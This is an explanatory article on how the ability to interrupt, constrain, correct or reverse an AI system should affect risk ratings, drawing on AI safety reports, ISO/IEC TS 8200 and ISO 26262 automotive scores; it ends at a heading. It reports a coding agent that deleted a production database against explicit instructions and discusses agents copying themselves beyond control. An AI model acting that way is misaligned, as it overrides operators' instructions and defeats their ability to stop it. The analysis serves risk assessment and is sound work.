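# Controllability in judging AI risk: how the ability to stop or correct a system changes its severity

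## What controlling an AI system means and how risks are rated

Controllability is how reliably people can stop, constrain or correct an AI system before or while it does harm. Many people who assess AI risks adjust their ratings for it, because an error that someone can stop usually does less damage than the same error left unchecked.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps with little human input. Suppose two companies each give an agent the job of removing duplicates from a database of a million customer records, and the same bug makes both agents delete genuine records at a thousand a minute. At company A, an engineer sees an alert and revokes the agent's password, which stops the deletion after one minute and 1,000 records. At company B, the agent runs on rented servers, the only employee with the login has left, and the hosting firm's support desk is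 closed for the weekend. Nobody can stop the agent, so it empties the database in sixteen hours and forty minutes, and company B loses a thousand times as many records as company A from the same error.

### Likelihood, severity and a third factor

An ordinary risk rating combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, as in the definition of risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Likelihood is how probable the harmful event is in a stated period or number of uses, and severity is how much harm follows if the event occurs. The rating needs to state the period or number of uses because, for a system that people use a million times a day, a 1% chance of harm per use is a much greater risk than a 1% chance per year.

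Assessors often set the two out in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other and a rating in each cell. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies with the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate both likelihood and severity, but they have some freedom in how they do so. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, include a one-word score such as "critical", a matrix cell described in words (unlikely, with high impact) and a matrix cell described in numbers, with a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

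Assessors also usually rate a risk twice, before and after safeguards, and call what remains afterwards the residual risk. Signatories of the Code make a similar comparison when they report on a model, between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, partly because someone may get round the safeguards or switch them off. A shutdown procedure is one such safeguard, so controllability can affect the residual rating without being scored separately.

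It can enter elsewhere too, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose company A puts the chance of the deletion bug at 1% a year. With no means of stopping the agent, the expected loss is 1% of a million, or 10,000 records a year. Suppose next that the engineer manages to stop it within a minute nine times in ten, and otherwise fails completely. The expected loss becomes

0.01 × (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000) = 1,009 records a year,

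which is about a tenth of what it was. An assessor can record this improvement as lower severity, because the average loss per event drops from 1,000,000 records to 100,900. Or the assessor can record it as lower likelihood, because the chance of losing the whole database drops from 1% to 0.1% a year. A separate controllability score beside the other two would also do. Any one of these is defensible. Using two at once is a mistake, because the engineer then counts twice and the risk looks a hundred times smaller than the unchecked risk, when it is only ten times smaller.

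Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, treat controllability as a separate factor. They place scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence is how hard it is to interrupt a course of harm once it has begun. However, they could not measure the two separately and used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Their chart therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but easy to interrupt, which is the kind of case a separate factor should identify.

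### Four abilities in one word

"Control" runs together at least four things that people may or may not be able to do:

- **Interruption** is halting a system's actions while it is running.
- **Constraint in advance** is limiting what the system can do before it starts, for instance by never giving it permission to delete.
- **Correction** is changing the system's behaviour or goals so that the fault does not recur.
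- **Reversal** is undoing harm that has already happened.

A real case shows how widely these can differ. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database, the live database a business runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Regaining control of the system was simple, so people could interrupt it. Constraint in advance failed because it consisted of an instruction, and a system can disobey an instruction but cannot take an action it lacks permission to take. Stopping the system does not restore the data, which requires a backup. If the system itself is unchanged, the restored database is as exposed to deletion as before.

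Other systems allow a different one of the four kinds of control. Controllers for fuel-injector pumps work too quickly for any person to step in, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, so engineers constrain them by setting strict limits beforehand and letting the automation run inside them. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can correct a fault in the next release but cannot halt the copies already running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

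Stopping a system may also fail to stop its effects. If an agent has released a self-copying malicious program, the program can keep spreading after the agent is shut down. Stix and colleagues therefore include under persistence both the difficulty of preventing further harmful actions by the system and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already started. Neither includes repairing the damage already done. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway without standing the fallen ones back up.

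Usage in the field is looser than this. In the guidance on agents by Casper and colleagues, "interruptibility" covers proportional intervention, reversible actions and tamper-proof oversight. These are sensible things to want from a product, but combining them into a single entry in a rating hides too much, because an agent may be easy to pause even when its actions are impossible to undo.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Control in this sense comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. For example, a hospital might be able to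 switch off its AI scheduling system at any moment but no longer employ anyone who can draw up a rota by hand. It would control the system but would have lost some control over getting nurses to patients, which is its actual goal. An assessor who wrote "can be switched off" would be correct but would miss that switching the system off would itself cause harm.

### Control and oversight

Oversight means watching a system, whether or not the watcher can act on what they see. A manager at company B who watched the record count on a dashboard all night would have had oversight of the agent but no control over it.

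Manheim and Homewood reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "control" and "oversight" and found the usage muddled in both fields. One of their sources, Cullen and Brennan's (2017) study of company boards, takes its definition of control from Herman (1981), who describes it as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Manheim and Homewood's own definition for AI adds that people exercise control before or during operation, by technical or managerial means, to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control, because a monitor that flags strange behaviour prevents nothing unless the person who gets the alert can intervene.

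The distinction between control and oversight depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad items. The inspection is oversight if one treats the line and the inspector as separate, but control if one treats them as a single system. This ambiguity is acceptable in a risk rating as long as the assessor states the boundary and nobody counts the inspector as both oversight and control.

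Legal language also blurs the distinction. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, "human oversight" of high-risk systems includes the ability to disregard and override their outputs, which is control by Manheim and Homewood's definition. Casper and colleagues treat interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, but their human oversight consists of decisions at defined points, including approvals before an agent may proceed, so it also includes some power to act. An assessor therefore learns very little from the phrase "human oversight is in place". Manheim and Homewood warn that some automated systems include a person only to tick a box, with no provision for that person's own judgement. An assessor needs to know which actions the person can take and whether the system will respond as directed.

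### The ISO/IEC framework

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200:2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to show the controller its state, through internal parameters or observable behaviour, and to carry out the controller's instructions to move from one state to another. Being able to observe the system without instructing it is not enough, and neither is having a stop button without a view of the system's state, because the controller would have to guess when to press it.

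The specification has four areas, which ISO/IEC list as state observability and state transition, the process and cost of transferring control, the reaction to uncertainty during a transfer, and verification and validation. Several of its terms are useful to an assessor:

- A **control point** is a part of the system's interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. The agent's password at company A worked as one.
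- A **transfer of control** is a change in who holds the control points. One controller releases them and another takes them over, and there may be a stretch in which it is unclear who is in charge. Company B never completed this step when its employee left.
- The **cost of control** is whatever the intervention uses up in time, energy, material and other resources, plus its side effects. The hospital that cannot write its own rota faces a high one.
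- An **out of control state** is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or cannot execute them. Possible causes include a broken communication link, a lack of resources, a security problem and "system defection".

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. They also want developers to test it through functional tests of the controls and retrospective validation. An assessor can then ask for the results, which are stronger evidence than a statement that a stop function exists.

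The specification sets out a framework for designing and testing controllability, but it does not score severity. Its definition of an out of control state is the same for a robot lawnmower that has lost its radio link and a system running part of a power grid. The controller can also be another machine, so a system could satisfy both conditions while no person is able to stop it. A risk rating requires a stricter form of controllability, based on how reliably people can intervene.

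### Two definitions of loss of control

People call a severe enough failure of control "loss of control". Two definitions of the term carry particular weight because large groups of experts negotiated them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines it as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as Stix and colleagues quote it, defines it as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

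Stix and colleagues compared the two definitions and found that they cover different events. The coding system that wiped the database counts under the Code because its users could not reliably direct it, but not under the report's definition, because regaining control was simple. They also found that the report's wording left unclear whether a system would count if people could control it only with great difficulty and expense.

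The 2026 edition closes that gap in its chapter on the subject, where Bengio and colleagues now write that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary keeps the old phrase about having "no clear path". The old phrase describes what people know at the time, while the new one describes what recovery would take, whether or not anyone has worked it out yet. The table applies each wording to four cases, all hypothetical except the database.

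| Case | EU Code | Report, "no clear path" | Report, "extremely costly or impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system deletes a database and is easy to stop | Yes | No | No |
| An agent copies itself widely; engineers know how to remove it, at a cost of billions | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to stop a system until, four days later, someone finds a cheap way | Yes | Yes, for four days | No |
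| Thieves steal a model, and it does what they tell it | Arguable | No | No |

The Code does not specify which humans must keep the ability to control the system, so it is unclear whether the theft counts as loss of control when the developer has lost that ability and the thieves have it. Under the report's phrase "outside of anyone's control", the theft does not count, however much harm the thieves do. Two assessors using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact and still report different numbers of loss-of-control incidents.

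Bengio and colleagues narrow the scope further by excluding what they call passive loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions or other important functions. An example would be a society where hospitals in general cannot write their own rotas without AI.

None of these definitions sets a level of severity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording for planning emergency responses, on the grounds that it confines the term to catastrophic and existential risks, and bases its classification on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But it acknowledges in a footnote that cases in which regaining control is impossible will vary in severity and will not always end in catastrophe or extinction. The Code's definition also covers much smaller events, such as the loss of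 a database. An assessor who knows that a scenario involves "loss of control" knows something about the prospects of intervening, but still has to ask how much harm the system would do.

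## Why the ability to intervene changes how severe a risk is

Harm from a faulty system usually builds up over time, so stopping the system prevents the harm it would have done later. An assessor with good reason to expect that the system will be stopped should therefore rate only the harm it does before then, which may be a small fraction of what it would do if it kept running. This reasoning fails when the system does most of its damage before anyone can react.

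### Wiener and Collingridge

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. A machine that works faster than its operators may finish a task before they understand what it is doing, so their criticism comes too late. Wiener compared the operators to a driver who hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

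Wiener thought that the power to stop a machine was not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. He gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles and still fall over because he cannot sense what position his body is in. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory was not too fast for him, and he could have switched it off on any morning, but he did not find out in time that he should.

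Wiener concluded that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. The less chance people have to intervene later, the more a risk rating depends on the system being right at the start.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, made a related argument about whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains the dilemma he saw. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies depend on it and changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could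 foresee the air pollution.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage in the meantime and is inexpensive to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), note that he called the expense of applying the remedy the "control cost". He was considering whole industries over decades, but the same quantities matter when an AI agent goes wrong over a weekend.

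He also held that one can judge how controllable a system is from the system alone, without predicting what it will do. Croy objects that controllability costs money and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Mistakes may be inevitable but also trivial or rare, so at least a rough forecast of severity has to come first. Croy thinks such forecasts are often possible, since people in 1990 could not predict every effect of the electric car but could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the automobile. Croy is right on this point, and the arithmetic below shows why.

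### How harm grows before a stop

The time to stop is the time people take to detect a problem, decide to act and carry out the action, plus the delay before the action takes effect. The benefit of shortening this time depends on how the harm grows.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fault does $10,000 of harm an hour at first and that the rate doubles every six hours, as it might if a faulty agent kept starting copies of itself. If T is the time to stop in hours, the total harm is

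harm(T) = $10,000 × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1).

The table compares this with a fault that causes a steady $10,000 of harm an hour and one that causes $1 million of harm at once, such as an agent publishing a company's trade secrets.

| How the harm grows | Stop after 6 hours | Stop after 24 hours | Stop after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 hours | $87,000 | $1.3 million | $22 million |
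| Steady | $60,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| All at once | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Stopping after 24 hours instead of 48 halves the steady harm and cuts the doubling harm by 94%, but it does not reduce the harm from the trade secrets. An assessor who expects a stop after 24 hours when it takes 48 will understate the steady harm by a factor of two and the doubling harm by a factor of 17. For harm that doubles, a range of stopping times therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

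Every harm eventually stops growing. Company B's agent had no records left to delete after sixteen hours and forty minutes, so stopping it later would have saved nothing. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the system no longer prevents the main harm, and it can come long before the damage is visible. Suppose the agent in the doubling example releases a self-copying program at hour 10, and the program will do $10 billion of damage whether or not the agent is still running. Stopping the agent at hour 9 limits the loss to about $158,000. Stopping it at hour 11 doesn't prevent the $10 billion of damage, even though nearly all of it is still to come.

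So the severity to rate is harm(T) if the stop comes before the point of no return, and the full loss if it comes after. The full loss can depend on what people do as well as what machines do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that once somebody has acted on a harmful output, stopping its source may prevent further damage but does not undo the earlier consequences.

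### Reliability usually matters more than speed

So far the stop always works. Let q be the probability that it works in time. Then

expected loss = q × (loss if stopped) + (1 − q) × (loss if never stopped).

Without the self-copying program, the doubling harm would take about 101 hours to destroy everything at stake, assumed here to be worth $10 billion. If people try to stop the system after 24 hours and succeed with probability q = 0.90, the expected loss is about $1,001 million. Raising q to 0.99 cuts the expected loss to about $101 million, a saving of roughly $900 million. Acting after 6 hours instead of 24, with q still at 0.90, saves only about $1.1 million.

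Improving reliability saves more here because almost all of the expected loss comes from the one case in ten in which the stop fails. But if the stop comes after 90 hours, when the system has already done $2.8 billion of harm, acting six hours sooner saves about $1.3 billion, twice what the same improvement in reliability would save. Speed can also improve reliability, since a quicker response is more likely to arrive before the point of no return. An assessor who includes that effect in q would double-count it by also crediting it as a separate benefit of speed.

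The formula also supports Croy's objection. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth $900 million per incident when $10 billion is at stake, but at most $90,000 when $1 million is at stake. The stop mechanism could be identical in both cases, so an engineer who examined only the mechanism could not tell whether the improvement was worth paying for.

The "loss if stopped" has to include the harm caused by stopping the system, such as the disruption at the hospital that cannot write its own rota. Stopping the system over a false alarm causes this harm too.

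### Counting each safeguard once

Controllability can affect a risk rating through likelihood, severity or recoverability (how far people can repair the harm afterwards). These correspond roughly to the three layers in *Defense in depth*, a reference entry that draws on a classification of threats to human survival. Prevention addresses a threat's origin, response addresses its growth, and resilience addresses its final stage. For the deletion bug, the layers would be withheld permissions, a password that an engineer can revoke, and a backup. These safeguards are separate, so an assessor can credit all three.

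If a threat has to get past every layer to do its full harm, the chances of it getting past each layer multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total risk, as the entry points out. But the chance at each layer has to be the chance given that the earlier layers have already failed. A backup that runs on the agent's own account may be useless when the agent deletes things, even if it works perfectly the rest of the time.

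Double counting, as in the example of company A's engineer, is harder to spot when one of the two counts falls under recoverability. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability that a catastrophe happens from the probability that people avoid permanent loss if it does. They warn that a good safeguard can lower the second probability, because it may mostly prevent catastrophes from which people would have recovered anyway.

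An assessor can underestimate the chance of permanent loss by counting a shutdown procedure twice, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, made up of 8 percentage points for recoverable catastrophes and 2 for unrecoverable ones. A new shutdown procedure cuts the recoverable part to 2 points and the unrecoverable part to 1. The chance of a catastrophe is now 3% and the chance of permanent loss has halved to 1%, but the recoverable share has dropped from 80% to 67%. Suppose an assessor lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3% because of the new procedure, then raises the recoverable share to 90% because people can shut the system down. That gives a 0.3% chance of permanent loss, less than a third of the true figure. The 3% already accounts for the procedure, and the catastrophes that remain are the ones it failed to prevent.

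The overlap may also be built into the scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. His highest severity level, "crushing", covers death and any permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, so anyone who adds a recoverability score to this scale will count permanence twice. A simple precaution is to record which score each safeguard changed and by how much.

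### Outcomes nobody can recover from

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguishes endurable risks, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, from terminal ones, which kill or permanently cripple their victims. He calls a risk existential if it is terminal for humanity as a whole. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, lists three forms such a catastrophe could take: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that humanity cannot escape.

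Both philosophers give these outcomes special weight, partly because of what they would destroy. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time. On this view, severity rises sharply once recovery becomes impossible. Bostrom's own version of the argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life in the far future counts as much as one today, and many people reject one or both assumptions.

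With ordinary hazards, people watch what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. Bostrom calls that approach unworkable for existential risks, and *The Precipice* likewise calls for foresight over trial and error, because these risks allow no second chances. When a stop fails in an ordinary accident, engineers find out why and make the next one more reliable. When the failure is terminal, nobody is left to fix anything. If a stop works 99% of the time and people need it in fifty separate incidents, the chance that it works every time is only about 61%. A few failures in fifty may be tolerable if the harm is repairable, but if it is terminal, there is no recovery from the first failure.

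Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that anything short of complete safety is insufficient where humanity's existence is at stake. His argument concerns what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. If he is right, q never reaches 1 for such a system, and no assessor should call the risk eliminated. Raising q is still worthwhile, because the chance of getting through all fifty incidents is about 0.5% at q = 0.90 and 61% at q = 0.99.

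An assessor should also be careful about giving a risk this special weight. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. An assessor who calls a harm permanent needs to explain why there would be no realistic way to recover from it. Without that requirement, anyone could move a risk to the top of the list by calling it irreversible.

Confusing severity with priority can also make the ranking wrong. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make its probability much greater or smaller. This seems to reverse the usual adjustment, which lowers a risk's rating when people can intervene. I think the two are compatible if Bostrom's claim is about priority and the usual adjustment is about severity. A risk that people can do a lot about may deserve a lower severity score and still deserve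 more of their effort.

### Controllable by whom?

The formula does not specify who must be able to stop the system. When a system malfunctions, its operator usually wants the harm to end, so the operator's stop button counts toward controllability, but it doesn't protect victims if the operator is causing the harm on purpose.

Controllability can make an AI system more dangerous when its user means harm. A criminal's agent for breaking into bank accounts is more dangerous if it obeys every command to pause, change targets or shut down, because an agent that went off course one time in ten would be less useful to the criminal. Controllable systems can also help people who want power over others. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how AI surveillance, prediction and persuasion could expand the influence of whoever controls the systems, even when the systems behave exactly as their operators intend.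 Ord's inescapable dystopia might be run on perfectly obedient machines. Yet Yampolskiy observes that discussions of the worst case usually assume a flawed superintelligence and leave out systems that are malevolent by design.

This is a strong objection to giving a system a single controllability score, but an assessor can address it by rating malfunction and misuse separately and defining q as the chance that somebody who wants the harm to end can end it. Suppose each could cost $10 billion, and the yearly chance is 1% for malfunction and 0.1% for misuse. The operator has a 99% chance of stopping a malfunction (q = 0.99). Only the hosting company can stop misuse, and it has a 30% chance of doing so (q = 0.30). Ignoring the small losses when a stop works, the expected loss is $1 million a year from malfunction and $7 million a year from misuse. An assessor who applied the operator's 0.99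 to both would estimate the loss from misuse at $100,000 a year, which is seventy times too low.

The reply is weaker when the person misusing the system is the head of the company or the government, since there may be no outsider with the power to stop them. The remaining checks are courts, elections, regulators and colleagues who refuse to go along, and it is hard to put a probability on whether these would work. Sienicki and Sienicki say that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe, and that the argument has to show why those checks would fail. Collingridge's work has a similar gap. He wanted people whom decision-makers usually ignore to have more say over technology, but Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide who is affected or how to give them influence over more powerful groups.

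Reducing one of the two risks can also increase the other. A secure central control that protects against malfunction gives more power to whoever holds it. This conflict is smaller if many people can halt the system but only a few, acting together, can redirect it, because a person who can only halt a system has fewer ways to abuse it. But more people can then halt it by mistake, which is a serious problem in a hospital.

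### Does a stop button encourage bolder use?

People who trust a stop button may give a system more to do. Economists call this risk compensation, and fixed limits on risk can produce it even when everyone is honest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how such limits work in other industries. A company estimates the risk of a decision and compares it with a limit set in advance. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again.

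Suppose the limit is an expected loss of $100 million per incident, and q is the probability that the stop works. Ignoring losses when it does work, a company with q = 0.90 can put $1 billion at stake, and a company with q = 0.99 can put $10 billion at stake. If both use their full allowance, the better stop leads to a larger deployment with the same expected loss. If the second company's q is actually 0.90, its expected loss is $1 billion, ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. Companies may be tempted to overstate a stop's reliability because the error may not be discovered until an emergency.

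The larger deployment may still be worth having, so this is not an argument against stop buttons. A hospital might reasonably let an AI system schedule operations because staff can overrule it, and patients might then get treated sooner. Croy makes a similar point about controllability in general: people develop technologies to achieve goals, and sometimes a pressing goal justifies accepting less control. But the assessor has to count the benefit of a larger deployment as a benefit and not as a lower risk, because a more useful system is not necessarily a safer one.

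The assessor can also demand evidence for q. To show with 95% confidence that a stop works at least 99% of the time, a company would need 299 successful trials in a row, under conditions like those of a real emergency. Most companies will not have this evidence, and until they do, it is sensible to assume a lower q. It also helps to report the loss without any stop next to the adjusted figure, so that readers can see if the potential loss is growing.

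An estimate of q also goes out of date as the system changes. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for when developers change a system faster than anyone can assess the changes and respond to them. For example, a value of q measured in March, when an agent could only read files, is a poor guide in June, when the agent can also send payments.

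## Controllability scores in car, machine and weapons safety

Car engineers have scored controllability since at least 2011, when the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared. This voluntary international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles contains the most explicit controllability scale in use. The first edition covered passenger cars, and the second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

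### Three scores and a safety level

An engineer using the standard starts with a hazard, such as a car steering itself out of its lane, and pairs it with a driving situation, such as a fast road with oncoming traffic. The engineer then gives the pair three scores:

- **Severity** runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for deaths and for injuries that the victim may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a vehicle is in that situation. E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time.
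- **Controllability** runs from C0, "controllable in general", to C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable". It measures how likely the driver or other people at risk are to avoid the harm.

The engineer assumes the fault happens and uses the scores to work out how carefully the manufacturer must guard against it, so exposure does not measure how likely the fault is.

An annex to the 2011 edition attaches percentages to the controllability classes. A hazard is C2 if at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm (Electronic Design, *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*), and C3 if fewer than 90% can (Ellims and Monkhouse, *Agonising Over ASILS*, 2018). Neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten in failure rate, so C1 requires at least 99% to succeed. The 2018 edition still grades C0 to C3 by the probability that a driver can intervene successfully (Shinde, Hajieghrary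 and colleagues, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In terms of q, the probability that an intervention works in time, C1 means at least 0.99, C2 between 0.90 and 0.99, and C3 below 0.90.

The three scores together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (the least demanding) to D. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. The standard sets the level with a lookup table, which Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) reproduce in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. The table amounts to adding the class numbers: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

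Suppose a fault makes a car pull towards oncoming traffic on a fast road. A head-on collision could kill, so severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is E4. The level then depends only on how many drivers can steer back in time.

| Controllability | Drivers in 1,000 who fail to avoid harm | Total | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10 or fewer | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
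| C2 | More than 10, up to 100 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3 | More than 100, up to all 1,000 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

One step of controllability changes the level as much as one step of severity. At E4, a fault that may well kill but that 95% of drivers can handle (S3, C2) gets level C, and so does a fault with survivable injuries that most drivers cannot handle (S2, C3). A reader who sees only the final letter cannot tell which kind of fault it is. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) stress in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* that a hazard with the highest severity can be rated A or QM, and that this rating does not make the harm less severe.

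### Why a low C score is worth money

Manufacturers need more hardware and more work to meet a higher level. EE World, a trade publication, lists duplicate components, error-correcting codes, built-in self-tests and watchdog circuits among what they add to meet the standard. They must also calculate hardware failure rates at levels B, C and D, and the testing becomes more complex at C and D, but none of this is required at QM.

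A manufacturer that can argue for C1 instead of C3 in the steering example therefore has to meet level B instead of level D, without changing the car. Ellims and Monkhouse call controllability the main factor left to influence, because the physics of a crash and people's driving habits largely determine severity and exposure. This can pull scores downwards even when everyone is honest, because if the evidence is thin and two scores both look defensible, it is tempting to choose the one with less strict requirements.

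Controllability scores are often based on little evidence. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, points out that a sound score would need extensive tests on a valid sample of drivers, using the warnings and controls of the actual design. But engineers assign the scores early in a project, when those details usually don't exist yet.

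Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. On a tightly curved exit ramp, the radar may fail to register the car in front, and the system may not slow down enough. A rear-end collision there rates S3 for severity, and the ramp rates E2 for exposure. The standard's examples suggest a controllability score of C0 or C1 for the loss of a driver-assistance system, so the result is QM. With C3 it would have been B. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the low score, given how often pilots have had trouble sharing control with automation. The hazard might still get a higher level, because the standard takes the worst result over all driving situations.

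The wording of the classes also leaves room for judgement. Electronic Design asks which drivers make up the 90% in C2, and how often "usually" is. If "usually" means just over half the time, a hazard could count as C2 even if 90% of drivers each avoided harm on only 51% of occasions and the other 10% never did. Only about 46% of the faults would then end safely. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a more detailed method and worked results, but only for collisions arising from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

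Van Eikema Hommes's most cautious remedy is to rate hazards by severity alone when there are no valid data for the other scores. Some people in the industry object to the cost, while others reply that it is small per vehicle in a large production run. Using severity alone seems right as a default, since anyone who wants a lower rating then has to justify it. But keeping the rule permanently would be wasteful, because a deadly fault that nearly every driver can handle would get the same level as one that nobody can.

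### Cars without an active driver

Engineers describe car automation on a scale from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver under certain conditions.

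A vehicle without an active driver usually scores C3, though this is better described as a cautious convention than as a requirement of the standard. EE World does present it as a requirement, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) says only that from Level 3 upwards the score will "generally rise to C3", because the person inside may be unable to drive at all. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance for Levels 4 and 5 and chose C3 as the most conservative option.

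Controllability also depends on whose reactions count. Shinde and colleagues define it by the timely reactions of the driver, so under their definition a car with no driver is uncontrollable. But the 2011 edition refers to the "persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle.

Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, show how much controllability can change a rating. Their unmanned vehicle follows a road-works lorry along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. At that speed people can generally get out of its way, so the team rated failures to detect obstacles as QM. They first rated the danger of the vehicle swerving into traffic as D. They then limited how sharply it could steer, so that it would drift into the next lane slowly enough for other drivers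 to react, and the rating dropped to B.

However, the level D requirement moved to the steering limit, because the lower rating holds only as long as the limit works. Similarly, a cap on how many records an AI agent can delete per minute may justify a lower rating for the agent, but the cap then has to be as dependable as the agent would have needed to be without it.

Two studies for the US Department of Transportation show how ratings change as automation increases. Researchers at the department's Volpe Center examined automated lane centring, which continuously steers a car to keep it in its lane. Becker and colleagues rated five hazards across 48 driving situations and kept the worst result for each hazard. They split Level 2 into two cases because some drivers had reportedly not paid attention when they were supposed to.

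| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | B | D | D | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D | D | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | B | D | D | D |
| Faulty handover between driver and system | B | B | D | D | D (if a person can take over) |
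| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D | D |

Four of the five hazards rise from B to D between the two Level 2 columns, as large a jump as the one from C1 to C3 in the steering example. The columns list the same hazards and differ in whether the driver is ready to take over. So a controllability score describes a machine together with the people around it, and it can be wrong if those people don't behave as the engineers expected.

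The score also depends on which other equipment still works. A driver with faulty brakes, for example, can still steer. Brewer and colleagues rated the same hazard, unintended sideways movement, a D when power steering caused it and a B when the brakes did.

### What the top class hides

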